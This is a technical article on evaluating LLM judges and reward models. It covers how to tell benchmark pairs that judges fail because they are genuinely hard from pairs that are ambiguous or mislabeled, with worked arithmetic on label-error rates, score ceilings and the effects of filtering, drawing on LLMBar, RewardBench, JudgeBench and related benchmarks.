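# Telling hard judge test pairs from ambiguous or mislabeled ones

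## What it means when a judge fails a test pair

Developers of language models often use another model, called a judge, to decide which of two responses to a prompt is better. Some judges are ordinary chat models that read both responses under written instructions and pick a winner. Others are reward models, which score each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. Developers use the verdicts to rank systems, pick the best of many candidate answers, and train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, so the reward model's mistakes can end up in the trained model.

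Researchers use test pairs to find out how far they can trust a judge. A test pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a gold label, which is the benchmark's record of which response is better. The response the label favors is called chosen and the other rejected. (The term also covers items with one chosen response and several rejected ones.) The judge sees everything except the label. It gets the point if its pick matches the label and fails the pair otherwise. A failure is therefore a mismatch between the judge's verdict and the label, and you can't tell from the score alone which of the two was wrong.

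### Why builders look for pairs that judges fail

Five public benchmarks of this kind recur in the literature. LLMBar (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*) has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more polished way. RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*) has nearly 3,000 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and its "Chat Hard" section includes all of LLMBar. RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) crosses subtle content errors with differences in style, so the wrong answer is sometimes the more attractively formatted one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to a difficult question in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding.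 *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces pairs with one chosen and three rejected responses across six domains, one of which, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers.

All five contain material that someone picked or built because judges would find it difficult. The plainest motive is that a benchmark every strong judge passes can't rank strong judges. Tan and colleagues pointed out that the best model had already reached 97% on RewardBench's math and code sets. Malik and colleagues wanted to leave room for scores to improve. Their new version of RewardBench gives judges four responses to choose from, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%, and models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Another motive is to match the work judges are used for. As models improve, their responses get harder to judge, and a test made of easy pairs gives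 little idea of how a judge will handle the hard ones.

A hard subset is the part of a benchmark that someone selects or builds because judges do badly on it. Builders look for difficult pairs in different ways. Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones, so they sampled several responses per question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions where some were right and some wrong. Zeng and colleagues used judges directly for most of LLMBar's adversarial part. They collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair, from four ChatGPT-based judges in two presentation orders, and discarded the pair if most of the verdicts matched the intended label. They then reviewed the remaining pairs by hand.

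Judges used to fail many test pairs. GPT-4o, given a fairly elaborate judging prompt, scored 56.6% on JudgeBench in 2024. On the RM-Bench comparisons where the wrong answer had the more favorable style, the reward model with the best overall average scored 46.6%, worse than guessing. More recently, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning at 94.7% on JudgeBench, 91.4% on LLMBar and 88.5% on a sample of RewardBench 2, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning at 88.4% on a sample of RM-Bench. The JudgeBench figures aren't strictly comparable, because Subramanian averages over the two orders of each pair, while Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts across the two orders as a failure. Some of their failures therefore reflect a change of verdict with position rather than a settled preference for the rejected response. At 94.7%, Opus 5.5 fails about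 19 JudgeBench pairs, so nine wrong labels could account for roughly half of its failures.

The items that judges still fail are usually assumed to be the really difficult ones. For example, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of judges that check whether a phone-operating agent completed its task, treats cases where at least four of five judging methods contradict the human label as fundamentally difficult for the underlying model. That threshold rules out a quirk of one method, but not a wrong human label, which would count against all five methods at once. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is more cautious about a similar step. Its main hard subset consists of the 245 items, out of 2,092, that at least one of seven judges got wrong. Because that selection depends on the errors of the judges under test, the paper adds a second subset of 139 items that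 were deliberately edited to be difficult.

### Hard, ambiguous and mislabeled pairs

A pair that strong judges fail may be in any of three conditions, and the benchmark's maintainers should handle each differently. All three depend on the correctness criterion, the written rule for deciding which response should win.

A hard pair has one defensible winner and a correct label, but many judges still get it wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for five European capitals whose English names contain no letter "a", and the criterion is whether the response obeys the instruction. One response is a bare list: London, Berlin, Rome, Lisbon, Dublin. The other is well formatted and gives a line of history for each city, but it includes Budapest, so the bare list wins. A judge that prefers the formatted response has made the kind of mistake the benchmark is meant to detect.

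Competent reviewers who apply the stated criterion to an ambiguous pair can defend either response, or neither. For example, a prompt might ask for a name for a bakery run by two sisters, where the responses are "Two Sisters Bread" and "Rise and Rye" and the criterion is "the more helpful response". Someone recorded a winner because the format required one, so a judge that picks the other name hasn't shown any weakness.

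The gold label of a mislabeled pair marks the worse response as the better one. For example, a prompt asks which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, and the criterion is factual accuracy. One response gives Jupiter, at just under ten hours, and the other gives Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun. The label favors Mercury, perhaps because the labeler confused the day with the year, so a judge that correctly chooses the Jupiter response fails the pair.

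Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use nearly the same division. They sort benchmark items into correctly labeled, mislabeled and subjective; the correctly labeled group includes both hard and easy pairs. The boundary between mislabeled and subjective matters because relabeling fixes only mislabeled items. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that treating every disagreement among labelers as noise, which more votes or more careful labelers would settle, assumes that a true answer exists. The Jupiter pair has a true answer, so correcting its label fixes it, but flipping the bakery pair's label would only replace one arbitrary label with another.

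Ambiguity was common in older preference sets. Zeng and colleagues cite agreement between human annotators of 66% on AlpacaFarm and 63% on MT-Bench, where chance would give 50%. On a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs, two experts judging only instruction following agreed 94% of the time. So the people who build a test set partly control the proportion of ambiguous pairs.

Whether a pair is hard depends on the judges available at the time, unlike whether it is ambiguous or mislabeled. Many pairs that were hard for GPT-4o in 2024 no longer are. As judges improve, they stop failing the hard pairs but keep failing the mislabeled ones until someone corrects the labels.

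### The arithmetic of disagreement

That drift can be put into numbers. Leave ambiguous pairs aside for a moment, so that every pair has a better response. Let e be the share of pairs with a wrong gold label, and a the judge's true accuracy, meaning how often it picks the response that really is better. Assume that the judge is as accurate on mislabeled pairs as on the others. With two responses per pair, there are four possible outcomes. For 1,000 pairs, 5% wrong labels and a judge that is right 90% of the time, they come out like this:

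| | Judge picks the better response | Judge picks the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct (950 pairs) | 855, counted as passes | 95, counted as failures |
| Label wrong (50 pairs) | 45, counted as failures | 5, counted as passes |

The judge disagrees with 140 labels. In 95 of those cases the judge is wrong and in 45 the label is, so 32% of the apparent failures are label errors, on a benchmark whose labels are 95% correct. In general, mislabeled pairs contribute ea to the disagreements and correctly labeled pairs contribute (1 − e)(1 − a). The share of disagreements that are label errors is therefore

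ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

A more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes and catches slightly more of the wrong labels, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its failures. At 97% true accuracy, the expected 77 disagreements consist of 28.5 judge errors and 48.5 wrong labels, so about 63% of the failures come from wrong labels. The two contributions are equal when a = 1 − e, that is, when the judge's error rate equals the label error rate.

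| True accuracy of the judge | Failures per 1,000 pairs | Share of failures that are label errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 320 | 11% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 230 | 17% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 140 | 32% | 86.0% |
| 95% | 95 | 50% | 90.5% |
| 97% | 77 | 63% | 92.3% |
| 99% | 59 | 84% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 50 | 100% | 95.0% |

(All rows assume that 5% of labels are wrong.)

A strong judge's failures thus tell us less about the judge than a weak one's do. When true accuracy rises from 97% to 99%, the judge's own errors fall by two thirds, from 28.5 to 9.5 per thousand pairs, but its recorded failures fall only from 77 to 59. On a benchmark the size of JudgeBench, that is a difference of about six pairs. Someone who reads a strong judge's failures to find its characteristic weaknesses will mostly find labeling errors.

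The result depends a good deal on e. With 1% wrong labels, only a quarter of the 97% judge's failures would be label errors. With 10%, label errors would make up half of even the 90% judge's failures. The share is slightly higher for items with three rejected responses, because a judge that errs on a mislabeled item may pick another wrong response instead of matching the label by accident.

The formula gives only a proportion, so someone has to look at the 140 pairs to find which 45 are mislabeled. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, for example, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had a human review disputed benchmark labels blind.

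### The ceiling on a judge's score

The same table of outcomes gives the accuracy that a benchmark will report. A judge scores a point when it is right about a correctly labeled pair or wrong about a mislabeled one, so

measured accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a).

A perfect judge scores 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so 5% wrong labels cap its score at 95%. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench on the premise that a good reward model will choose correctly 100% of the time, provided someone has verified that one answer really is better. The ceiling falls below 100% by the share of pairs where that verification failed. Wrong labels also multiply the gap between judges' scores by 1 − 2e. At 5% wrong labels, the seven-point gap between a 90% judge and a 97% judge is measured as 6.3 points.

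If a judge scores above 1 − e, where e is the fraction of pairs that are mislabeled, it must be agreeing with some of the labeler's mistakes, because the correct labels alone can't account for that score.

Ambiguous pairs also lower the ceiling, but for a different reason. Suppose that 60% of experts prefer response A and 40% prefer B, and that the gold label records the view of one expert drawn at random. A judge that always picks A will match the label 60% of the time, one that always picks B will match it 40% of the time, and any mixture falls in between. Expected agreement on that pair therefore can't exceed 60%, however capable the judge. If the label is instead the majority vote of five such experts, it favors A 68% of the time, so the ceiling rises only to 68%.

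*TASTE* (2026) is a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs. Five designers voted on each pair, and the ceiling for a pair is the majority's share of the votes. The panel was unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. The ceilings for these groups are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and their weighted mean is 0.741, which is how well a single designer does on average. On this view, a validation score above about 0.78 should raise suspicion of leaked data or misaligned labels.

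This cap is easy to confuse with the rate at which human labelers agree with each other, which is lower. Two experts drawn at random from the 60/40 population agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a judge that always picks the majority view agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) made the general point in the title of their paper, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge matched individual human choices 72.4% of the time, while independent annotators matched each other on 59.1% of the pairs they had in common. That doesn't necessarily make the judge a better critic than the people, since it may only have sided with the majority more consistently than a single person does.

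The majority label depends on who is on the panel. In one comparison reported in *Whose Gold?* (2026), the majority of experts and the majority of crowd workers picked opposite winners for one in eleven pairs. A judge that always matches one group's majority would fail those pairs under the other group's labels.

The losses from mislabeled and ambiguous pairs add up. A test set of 1,000 pairs might have 850 sound pairs, 50 mislabeled ones, and 100 ambiguous ones on which experts split 60/40 and the label is one expert's vote. A perfect judge that picks the majority view on the ambiguous pairs would match 850 + 60 = 910 labels on average and score 91%. The other 90 pairs would count as failures even though the judge made no mistakes.

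### What happens when builders keep only the failures

A builder who runs a model over an ordinary set of pairs and keeps only the ones it fails can greatly increase the share of wrong labels. In the running example, the filter model is right 90% of the time and fails 140 pairs, which become the benchmark. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 32% without anyone making a new labeling error.

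A second judge that is also 90% accurate, with errors unrelated to the first one's, would get 9.5 of the 95 correctly labeled pairs wrong among the 140 survivors and contradict the label on 40.5 of the 45 mislabeled ones. Its measured accuracy would be 64%, which would make the benchmark look very hard, but 81% of its failures would be label errors. Even a perfect judge would score only 68%, because it would contradict all 45 wrong labels.

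A more accurate filter model raises the rate of wrong labels more. One with 60% accuracy would raise it only from 5% to about 7%, and one that guesses wouldn't raise it at all. The risk therefore grows as builders use the strongest available models to find pairs that are still difficult.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect at scale, though on image classification and not on judges. Guo gives the share of wrong labels among the items that survive a filter as θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole pool, c is the share of mislabeled items that survive, and f is the share of all items that survive. (The example above gives 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14 = 0.32.) Guo used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection that people have since relabeled twice. By the main relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Among the images that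 one ordinary classifier got wrong, the share was 28%. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear verdict were mislabeled. Each halving of the number of survivors multiplied the share of wrong labels by roughly 1.4.

Another 26% of that strictest set had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, which is about as close as image classification comes to an ambiguous pair. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single kind of object that no model could name, which is what a builder looking for hard images would have wanted. Guo compares a strict filter to a detector of label errors, except that the builder keeps the images it flags.

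This doesn't always hold, for two reasons. First, models often fail on the same items. If the 66 classifiers had erred independently, they would all have misclassified almost no correctly labeled images, and nearly all the images left after filtering would have been label errors. The actual figure was only 61%. The toy calculation with the second judge overstates the effect for the same reason, since real judges fail on many of the same hard pairs. Second, people can remove bad items after the filter. ImageNet-A was also built from images that a model misclassified, but human annotators then selected the clear ones, and Guo found about 10% wrong labels there, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. LLMBar had a similar hand check after its filter. The rates from images don't simply carry over to judges, so the rate of wrong labels in published hard subsets for judges needs to be measured directly.

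### When the judge shares the labeler's mistakes

The arithmetic throughout assumes that the judge and the labeler err independently. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) formally states that once the truth about an item is fixed, the judge's verdict and the labeler's label carry no further information about each other. Unless the labeler's errors are corrected for, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the labeler rather than with the truth.

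There are good reasons to doubt that a judge is equally accurate on mislabeled and correctly labeled pairs. If a wrong label comes from a clerical slip, the judge should do as well on that pair as on any other. But if a long, confident and false answer misled the labeler, it may well mislead the judge too. Let b be the judge's accuracy on mislabeled pairs, and let a now be its accuracy on correctly labeled ones. The share of failures that are label errors is then eb / (eb + (1 − e)(1 − a)), and measured accuracy is (1 − e)a + e(1 − b).

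If the judge with a at 90% repeats half of the labeler's mistakes, b is 50%. The judge then has 120 failures instead of 140, of which 21% are label errors, and its measured accuracy rises from 86% to 88%. If it repeats all of the labeler's mistakes, it fails 95 pairs, all of them its own errors, and its measured accuracy is 90.5%. Shared mistakes therefore make both the judge and the labels look more accurate.

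On the preference benchmarks Land and Bikel studied, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels they had detected as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They couldn't tell from the responses alone whether benchmark material had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. On a test of 1,000 pairs with 50 wrong labels, a 40-point difference in agreement with those labels would credit the model with 20 extra pairs, raising its measured accuracy by two points.

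A judge can also share a bias with the model that labeled the pair, since some gold labels come from an earlier model's ratings. Land and Bikel show a pair on Japanese business etiquette where the chosen response falsely claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. They attribute the label to an automatic judge's bias toward longer responses. A newer judge with the same bias will pass that pair, so the labeling error won't appear among its failures.

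Filtering has the same problem, because a filter model that repeats the labeler's mistakes passes the mislabeled pairs, which keeps them out of the hard subset. Guo's figures and the formula imply that all 66 classifiers failed on only about a fifth of ImageNet's mislabeled images. At least one classifier reproduced the wrong label on the rest, which is perhaps unsurprising for models trained on ImageNet labels.

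Judges also share mistakes with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found their errors so correlated that the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote. If nine judges all reject a gold label, that is a reason to recheck the pair, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions, because they may all be making the same mistake.

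## Writing correctness criteria that leave one defensible winner

Finding out afterwards whether a failed pair is hard or merely ambiguous takes a lot of work, but a builder can prevent much of the ambiguity by making a few decisions before anyone labels a pair. The first is what "better" means, which might be following the instruction, factual accuracy, safety, or what readers like. Since a response can be accurate and still fail to follow the instruction, the builder also has to decide which quality comes first when two conflict. The builder then has to decide how to handle ties and what would settle a disagreement between two reviewers, whether that is a word count, an answer key, a reference document, or only a third reviewer's opinion.

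If the builder leaves these questions open, labelers answer them pair by pair and inconsistently. Zeng and colleagues give an example from AlpacaFarm, one of the older preference sets. The prompt asks for a single yes-or-no question, and the responses are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The first is labeled as better, for reasons nobody can now reconstruct.

### Turning a vague criterion into a usable one

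Two reviewers use the criterion "choose the more helpful response" to judge two answers to the prompt "In no more than 30 words, why does the Moon have phases?" Response A has 22 words: "The Sun always lights half of the Moon, and as the Moon orbits Earth we see different amounts of that lit half." Response B gives the same explanation in about 90 words, names the eight phases, and corrects the common belief that Earth's shadow causes them. One reviewer picks A because the user wanted something short. The other picks B because it clears up a misconception the user may well have. Both have applied the criterion properly, so the pair is ambiguous.

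A more usable criterion might read:

1. Check the requirements that the prompt states outright, such as length, format or language. A response that breaks one loses to a response that breaks none.
2. If that doesn't separate the responses, look for major errors and omissions, meaning ones that would leave the reader with a wrong or useless answer. The reviewer must name the evidence. A response with a major error loses to a response without one.
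3. If neither step separates them, drop the pair. Tone and polish never decide it.

Response A now wins at step 1, and anyone who doubts it can count the words.

The order of the steps can still leave a single winner that is hard to defend. Suppose A had claimed, in under 30 words, that Earth's shadow causes the phases. It would still win at step 1 against a correct response that ran too long, though many users would rather have the true answer. Tan and colleagues use this order in their framework for JudgeBench, with instruction following first, correctness second and style last. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Spain, and "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2" because it at least attempts an answer. The order is harder to justify for the altered Moon pair, where both responses attempt an answer.

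A builder can avoid ruling on such conflicts by also dropping any pair in which steps 1 and 2 favor different responses. Malik and colleagues did something close to this in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". They thought it was unclear whether a poor response that meets the constraint beats a good one that misses it. So they took all four responses to a prompt from the same model, which keeps their general quality roughly level, and removed the constraints that most damaged the writing, such as one requiring each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

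Repairing the pair is sometimes easier than repairing the criterion. Zeng and colleagues found a prompt that asked for an inversion of "The trees were covered with snow." One response negated the sentence and the other swapped the trees and the snow, both possible readings of "invert". They changed the prompt to ask for a syntactic inversion. Both responses were then wrong, so they rewrote one as "Covered with snow were the trees."

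### Expert judgment under a narrow rule

LLMBar's only criterion is how well a response follows the instruction. Zeng and colleagues drew the 100 pairs in its "natural" part from existing preference data and examined each one. If a pair had no objective winner or was mislabeled, they edited it, or discarded it when editing was too difficult. They reviewed the 319 adversarial pairs the same way after automatic filtering. In one pair that passed the filter, the intended winner gave the surface area of a cube with side 4 as 144, which the reviewers corrected to 96.

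The 94% agreement on 80 LLMBar pairs comes from a test of whether the rule left one winner. The two experts were LLMBar authors who hadn't curated the pairs, so they didn't know the labels. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs (90%) and 57 of 60 adversarial ones (95%). That difference means little because, with only 20 natural pairs, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate runs from about 70% to 97%.

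For comparison, Zeng and colleagues cite the 63% for MT-Bench and 71.7% for FairEval, another older set for testing judges. The FairEval number is an annotation accuracy, which measures how often people match a reference answer, while the MT-Bench number is a rate of agreement. If two annotators each pick the right response with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An accuracy of 71.7% then corresponds to only about 59% agreement, and 63% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 75%, so MT-Bench ranks above FairEval on either measure. LLMBar's 94% agreement would correspond to about 97% accuracy.

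The conditions also differed. MT-Bench includes ties, which give two people another way to disagree, while LLMBar's annotators had to pick a winner and were colleagues of the people who wrote the rule. Most importantly, the curators had already deliberately removed the pairs they thought people would disagree about, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the narrow rule and how much from the selection. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right.

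The study does show, however, that a pair can be hard for models and clear to people, so a builder doesn't have to accept ambiguous pairs to make a test hard. The two annotators agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs, but the best GPT-4 judge of 2023 scored 82.8% on them, and two reward models from AlpacaFarm scored 31.1% and 38.0%, well below chance.

Part of the difficulty came from prompts that left out the rule. GPT-4 scored 73.1% on the adversarial pairs with a plain prompt asking which output was better, and 80.8% when Zeng and colleagues added written rules that put executing the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail. ChatGPT, a weaker judge, didn't improve. If labelers work from a written criterion that the judge's prompt omits, some of the recorded failures will reflect only a difference in standards.

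Even a narrow rule leaves some arguable cases. One LLMBar prompt reads "Make up a nickname for me." One response asks the user for an interesting fact to work from, and the other offers "Nickname". The first response is labeled as better, on the grounds that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname. That is reasonable, but a strict reader could argue that only the second response did what the user asked.

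### Answer keys and tests

When a question has a known answer, the answer key can determine which response wins. Tan and colleagues drew JudgeBench's questions from MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple-choice questions), the reasoning and mathematics parts of LiveBench, and LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems). They used an automatic check to sort GPT-4o's responses to each question into correct and incorrect. Because both responses in a pair come from the same model, superficial features reveal little about which one is correct. For example, correct responses average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and incorrect ones 561.

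Automatic checks sometimes mark a correct response wrong, for example because it gives the right option in the wrong format. A pair could then contain two correct responses, with one labeled wrong. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, check the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench responses against the question and the correct answer. They discarded every response on which the two checks disagreed. On MMLU-Pro, the checks agreed on about 97.7% of GPT-4o's responses, and manual inspection traced the disagreements to formatting.

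In the second check, GPT-4o-mini used the same answer key, so it couldn't catch errors in the key, which are one source of mislabeled pairs. It also checked only whether the response selected the right option, not whether the argument for it was sound.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, give some idea of how often that second gap matters. They built pairs in a similar way from college-level and mathematical questions about images, then had subject experts read the reasoning in the responses that reached the right answer. The experts found flaws in about 40% of them, and those examples were removed. The responses came from models of late 2024 and earlier, and the rate probably doesn't hold for newer models or for text questions. Still, a pair labeled by the final answer alone may contain two responses with flawed reasoning, one of which happened to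 reach the right answer. A reviewer applying a standard of "factual and logical correctness" could fairly reject both.

An answer key makes ties easy to handle. Every JudgeBench pair has exactly one correct response, so a judge that calls a tie is wrong. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and give credit if it picks the correct response once and calls a tie once, but not if it calls a tie twice. This rule has a large effect on some judges' scores. PandaLM, a small model trained for judging, called a tie in 479 of 700 judgments and scored 13%.

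### Counting only major errors and omissions

Captions and other open-ended responses have no answer key, so Yasunaga and colleagues hired annotators through a data company. Three annotators assessed each pair, deciding first whether each response was correct and then which was better.

In the pilot rounds, annotators often disagreed over minor details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The team then told them to consider only major errors and to count major omissions, so that "this is a photo of a person" fails as a detailed caption even though it is true. The share of unanimous correctness verdicts rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Because the team revised the instructions over several pilots, this change may not account for the whole gain, though they single it out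 as a key improvement.

The annotators still split on a quarter of the correctness verdicts, and the majority decided those. For the comparisons, the builders dropped a pair if the three annotators gave three different answers or if the majority called it a tie.

They also separated the pairs by how the winner was decided. If the annotators found one response correct and the other incorrect, the pair went into a correctness category, which has 623 pairs. If both were correct or both incorrect, the annotators' preference decided the winner, and the pair went into a separate category of 654. Readers can therefore see whether a judge's errors were about correctness or preference.

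Whether an error is "major" is a matter of degree, so the instructions need definitions, examples and proofreading. The published annotation form lists three kinds of major error but describes a reasoning error, presumably by mistake, as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning".

### A specified flaw that the judge must find

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the winner of each pair before either conversation is written. Each pair consists of two multi-turn conversations about the same reference document. A program chooses one of seven flaws, the turn where it will occur, and the conversation that will contain it. The flaws include contradicting an earlier turn, inventing an answer the document doesn't support, refusing a question the document answers, and burying the answer in a disorganized reply. A model then writes one sound conversation and one with the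 chosen flaw.

The sound conversation includes a temptation similar to the one in the flawed conversation. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the sound conversation also asks something the document can't answer, and the assistant says so. The sound conversation isn't just a corrected copy of the flawed one, because a judge could then find the flaw by comparing the two texts.

At this stage the label records only what the generating model was told to do, and it may not have done it. Tang and colleagues therefore have a model that knows the intended label run three checks:

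| Check | What it removes | Pairs left, out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Plans that can't produce the flaw, such as a failure to ask for clarification when all the user's questions are precise | 1,194 |
| Adherence | Pairs where the flaw is missing, turns up in the wrong place or has others beside it, or where a conversation otherwise departs from its plan | 1,031 |
| Grounding | Pairs with factual claims outside the flawed turn that the document doesn't support | 821 |

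Nearly a third of the pairs failed, but not all of them were mislabeled. For example, an extra unsupported claim doesn't change the winner if it is in the flawed conversation, but it might if it is in the supposedly sound one. A builder who relied only on the generation prompt would have kept both kinds of pair.

The adherence check rejected 130 of the 174 pairs with a disorganized reply, but none with an invented answer or an unnecessary refusal. An assistant either refuses a question or it doesn't, whereas disorganization comes in degrees. When the model scrambled a reply only a little, the checker often found it clear enough, but heavier scrambling could lose or distort a fact, which gave the pair a different flaw. Builders who want labels they can verify will do better with yes-or-no criteria.

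Tang and colleagues also ask more of the judge than a choice between two conversations. It gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, locates the flawed turn and names the type of flaw:

c = 1 if ŷ = y, r̂ = r and t̂ = t; otherwise c = 0.

Here y is the better conversation, r is the flawed turn, t is the type of flaw, and hats mark the judge's answers. With five-turn conversations and seven types of flaw, a judge that guesses would get all three right once in 70 tries (2 × 5 × 7), instead of being right half the time when it only has to pick the better conversation. A judge that prefers the right conversation for an irrelevant reason will usually fail too.

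However, a label that gives the conversation, the turn and the type of flaw leaves people three things to dispute. A judge that picks the right conversation and turn gets no credit if it calls the flaw evasion when the label is failure to ask for clarification. When Tang and colleagues dropped the flaw type from the scoring, the ranking of the 21 judges hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.968). The turn seems more useful for telling hard pairs from bad ones, because a judge that rejects the label has to point to a particular reply, which a reviewer can then read.

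The model that writes the responses has an advantage as a judge in RankJudge and a disadvantage in JudgeBench. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the RankJudge pairs, and it ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller parallel set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. On JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs made from GPT-4o's responses and 44.8% on pairs made from its own, while GPT-4o's scores on the two sets differed by less than three points. A likely explanation is that JudgeBench collects errors that the model made while trying to answer correctly. RankJudge uses flaws that the model could produce on request, so it can probably recognize them too.

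### Several right answers, and answers only experts know

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, so a pair that compares "red" with "green" would be ambiguous under any sensible criterion. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 prompts of this kind for the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, each with several right and several wrong answers. They don't pick a winner among the right answers.

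Instead, they look at the scores a judge gives all the answers. Part of the result depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" 8 and 7, and the wrong answer "brown" 3. The right answers lead by 4 and differ by only 1, so the model meets both conditions. If the scores are 9, 4 and 3, the right answers lead by only 1 and differ by 5. The model then meets the first condition but fails the second, because it strongly prefers one right answer to the other when it shouldn't.

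This lets a benchmark test for the absence of a winner. It works only if the builder can say which answers are right, so it wouldn't help with a pair of suggested names for a bakery.

The opposite problem is a question with one right answer that few people can recognize. Reviewers may then disagree because the question is bad or because it is too hard for them. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry by Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023), isn't a judge benchmark, but its validation addresses this problem. Two experts in the subject and three skilled people from other fields attempt each question, and the non-experts may search the web. The experts' answers are evidence that the question has an objective answer, and the non-experts' failures are evidence that it is hard.

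Experts in the GPQA study chose the recorded answer only 65% of the time, partly because they made mistakes. After answering, they saw the question writer's explanation and could say whether they had slipped or still objected. Discounting the clear mistakes they recognized raised the figure to 74%. The strictest subset, Diamond, keeps 198 questions that the experts answered correctly and most people from outside the field didn't. Builders of judge benchmarks could use the same procedure on pairs by having experts choose first, then showing them the case for the label and asking again.

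### The cost of narrow criteria

All these methods gain clarity partly by excluding some cases. Zeng and colleagues discarded a pair of near-identical refusals to hack a Facebook account because choosing between them was only a matter of taste. Malik and colleagues excluded four categories of request from their safety domain, including subjective matters and underspecified questions, because people still disagree about how a model should handle them. For factual accuracy, they kept only items on which two models agreed, which removed around 30%.

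Yet developers also use judges to compare stories, apologies and advice, where much of the difference is taste. A high score under a narrow criterion may not carry over to that work. On the preference pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.7% and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 68.4%. On pairs that tested for social bias, where the right response is always that the picture doesn't give enough information, Gemini scored 94.5% and Llama scored 52.0%. Someone who had seen only the bias scores would have expected a large difference on preferences too.

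Strict checking can also distort the mix of pairs in a benchmark. In RankJudge, disorganized replies were the second-hardest flaw for judges to identify, and the checks removed most of them. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, and all of them survived the adherence check. Flaws that are hard to verify may often be hard for judges too, so strict checking can make the test easier than intended.

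Builders who want to cover taste can keep those pairs in a separate set and record how the reviewers' votes split, as TASTE does.

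## How wrong and ambiguous labels get into hard pairs

A careful criterion only helps if the labels are based on it, and often they aren't. Many gold labels in public benchmarks come from a procedure rather than from a person who judged the two responses against a written rule. The label may come from an answer key, unit tests, or a GPT-4 score, or from planting an error in one response and calling the other the winner. People usually checked the results afterwards, but bad pairs still got through.

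Most of the examples below come from Land and Bikel, who used a statistic on many models' answers to flag suspicious items, read every item above a cutoff, and identified the cause of many of the bad labels. They published only a selection, so the examples don't show how common each cause is. These pairs were also found because strong models disagreed with their labels, so errors that fool strong models too are probably underrepresented.

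The causes fall into five groups: answer keys copied from an earlier dataset, automatic checkers that grade responses incorrectly, labeling rules based on something other than which response is better, pairs with no single better response, and faults in the code that generates or stores the data.

### Answer keys copied from an earlier dataset

One JudgeBench question concerns a hawk that drops its prey from a height of 180 m. The prey falls along the curve y = 180 − x²/45, and the question asks how far it travels before it hits the ground. It lands at x = 90, so the length of its path is

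L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + 4x²/2025) dx ≈ 209.1 m.

The answer key has 198.7 m. The chosen response gives 198.7 m and the rejected one gives 202.7 m, and both are wrong. Each sets up the integral correctly but never evaluates it, instead appealing to numerical methods and giving a figure that matches one of the options.

A reviewer can reject the key without calculus. The straight line from the hawk to the landing point is √(180² + 90²) ≈ 201.2 m long, and a curved path can't be shorter than that.

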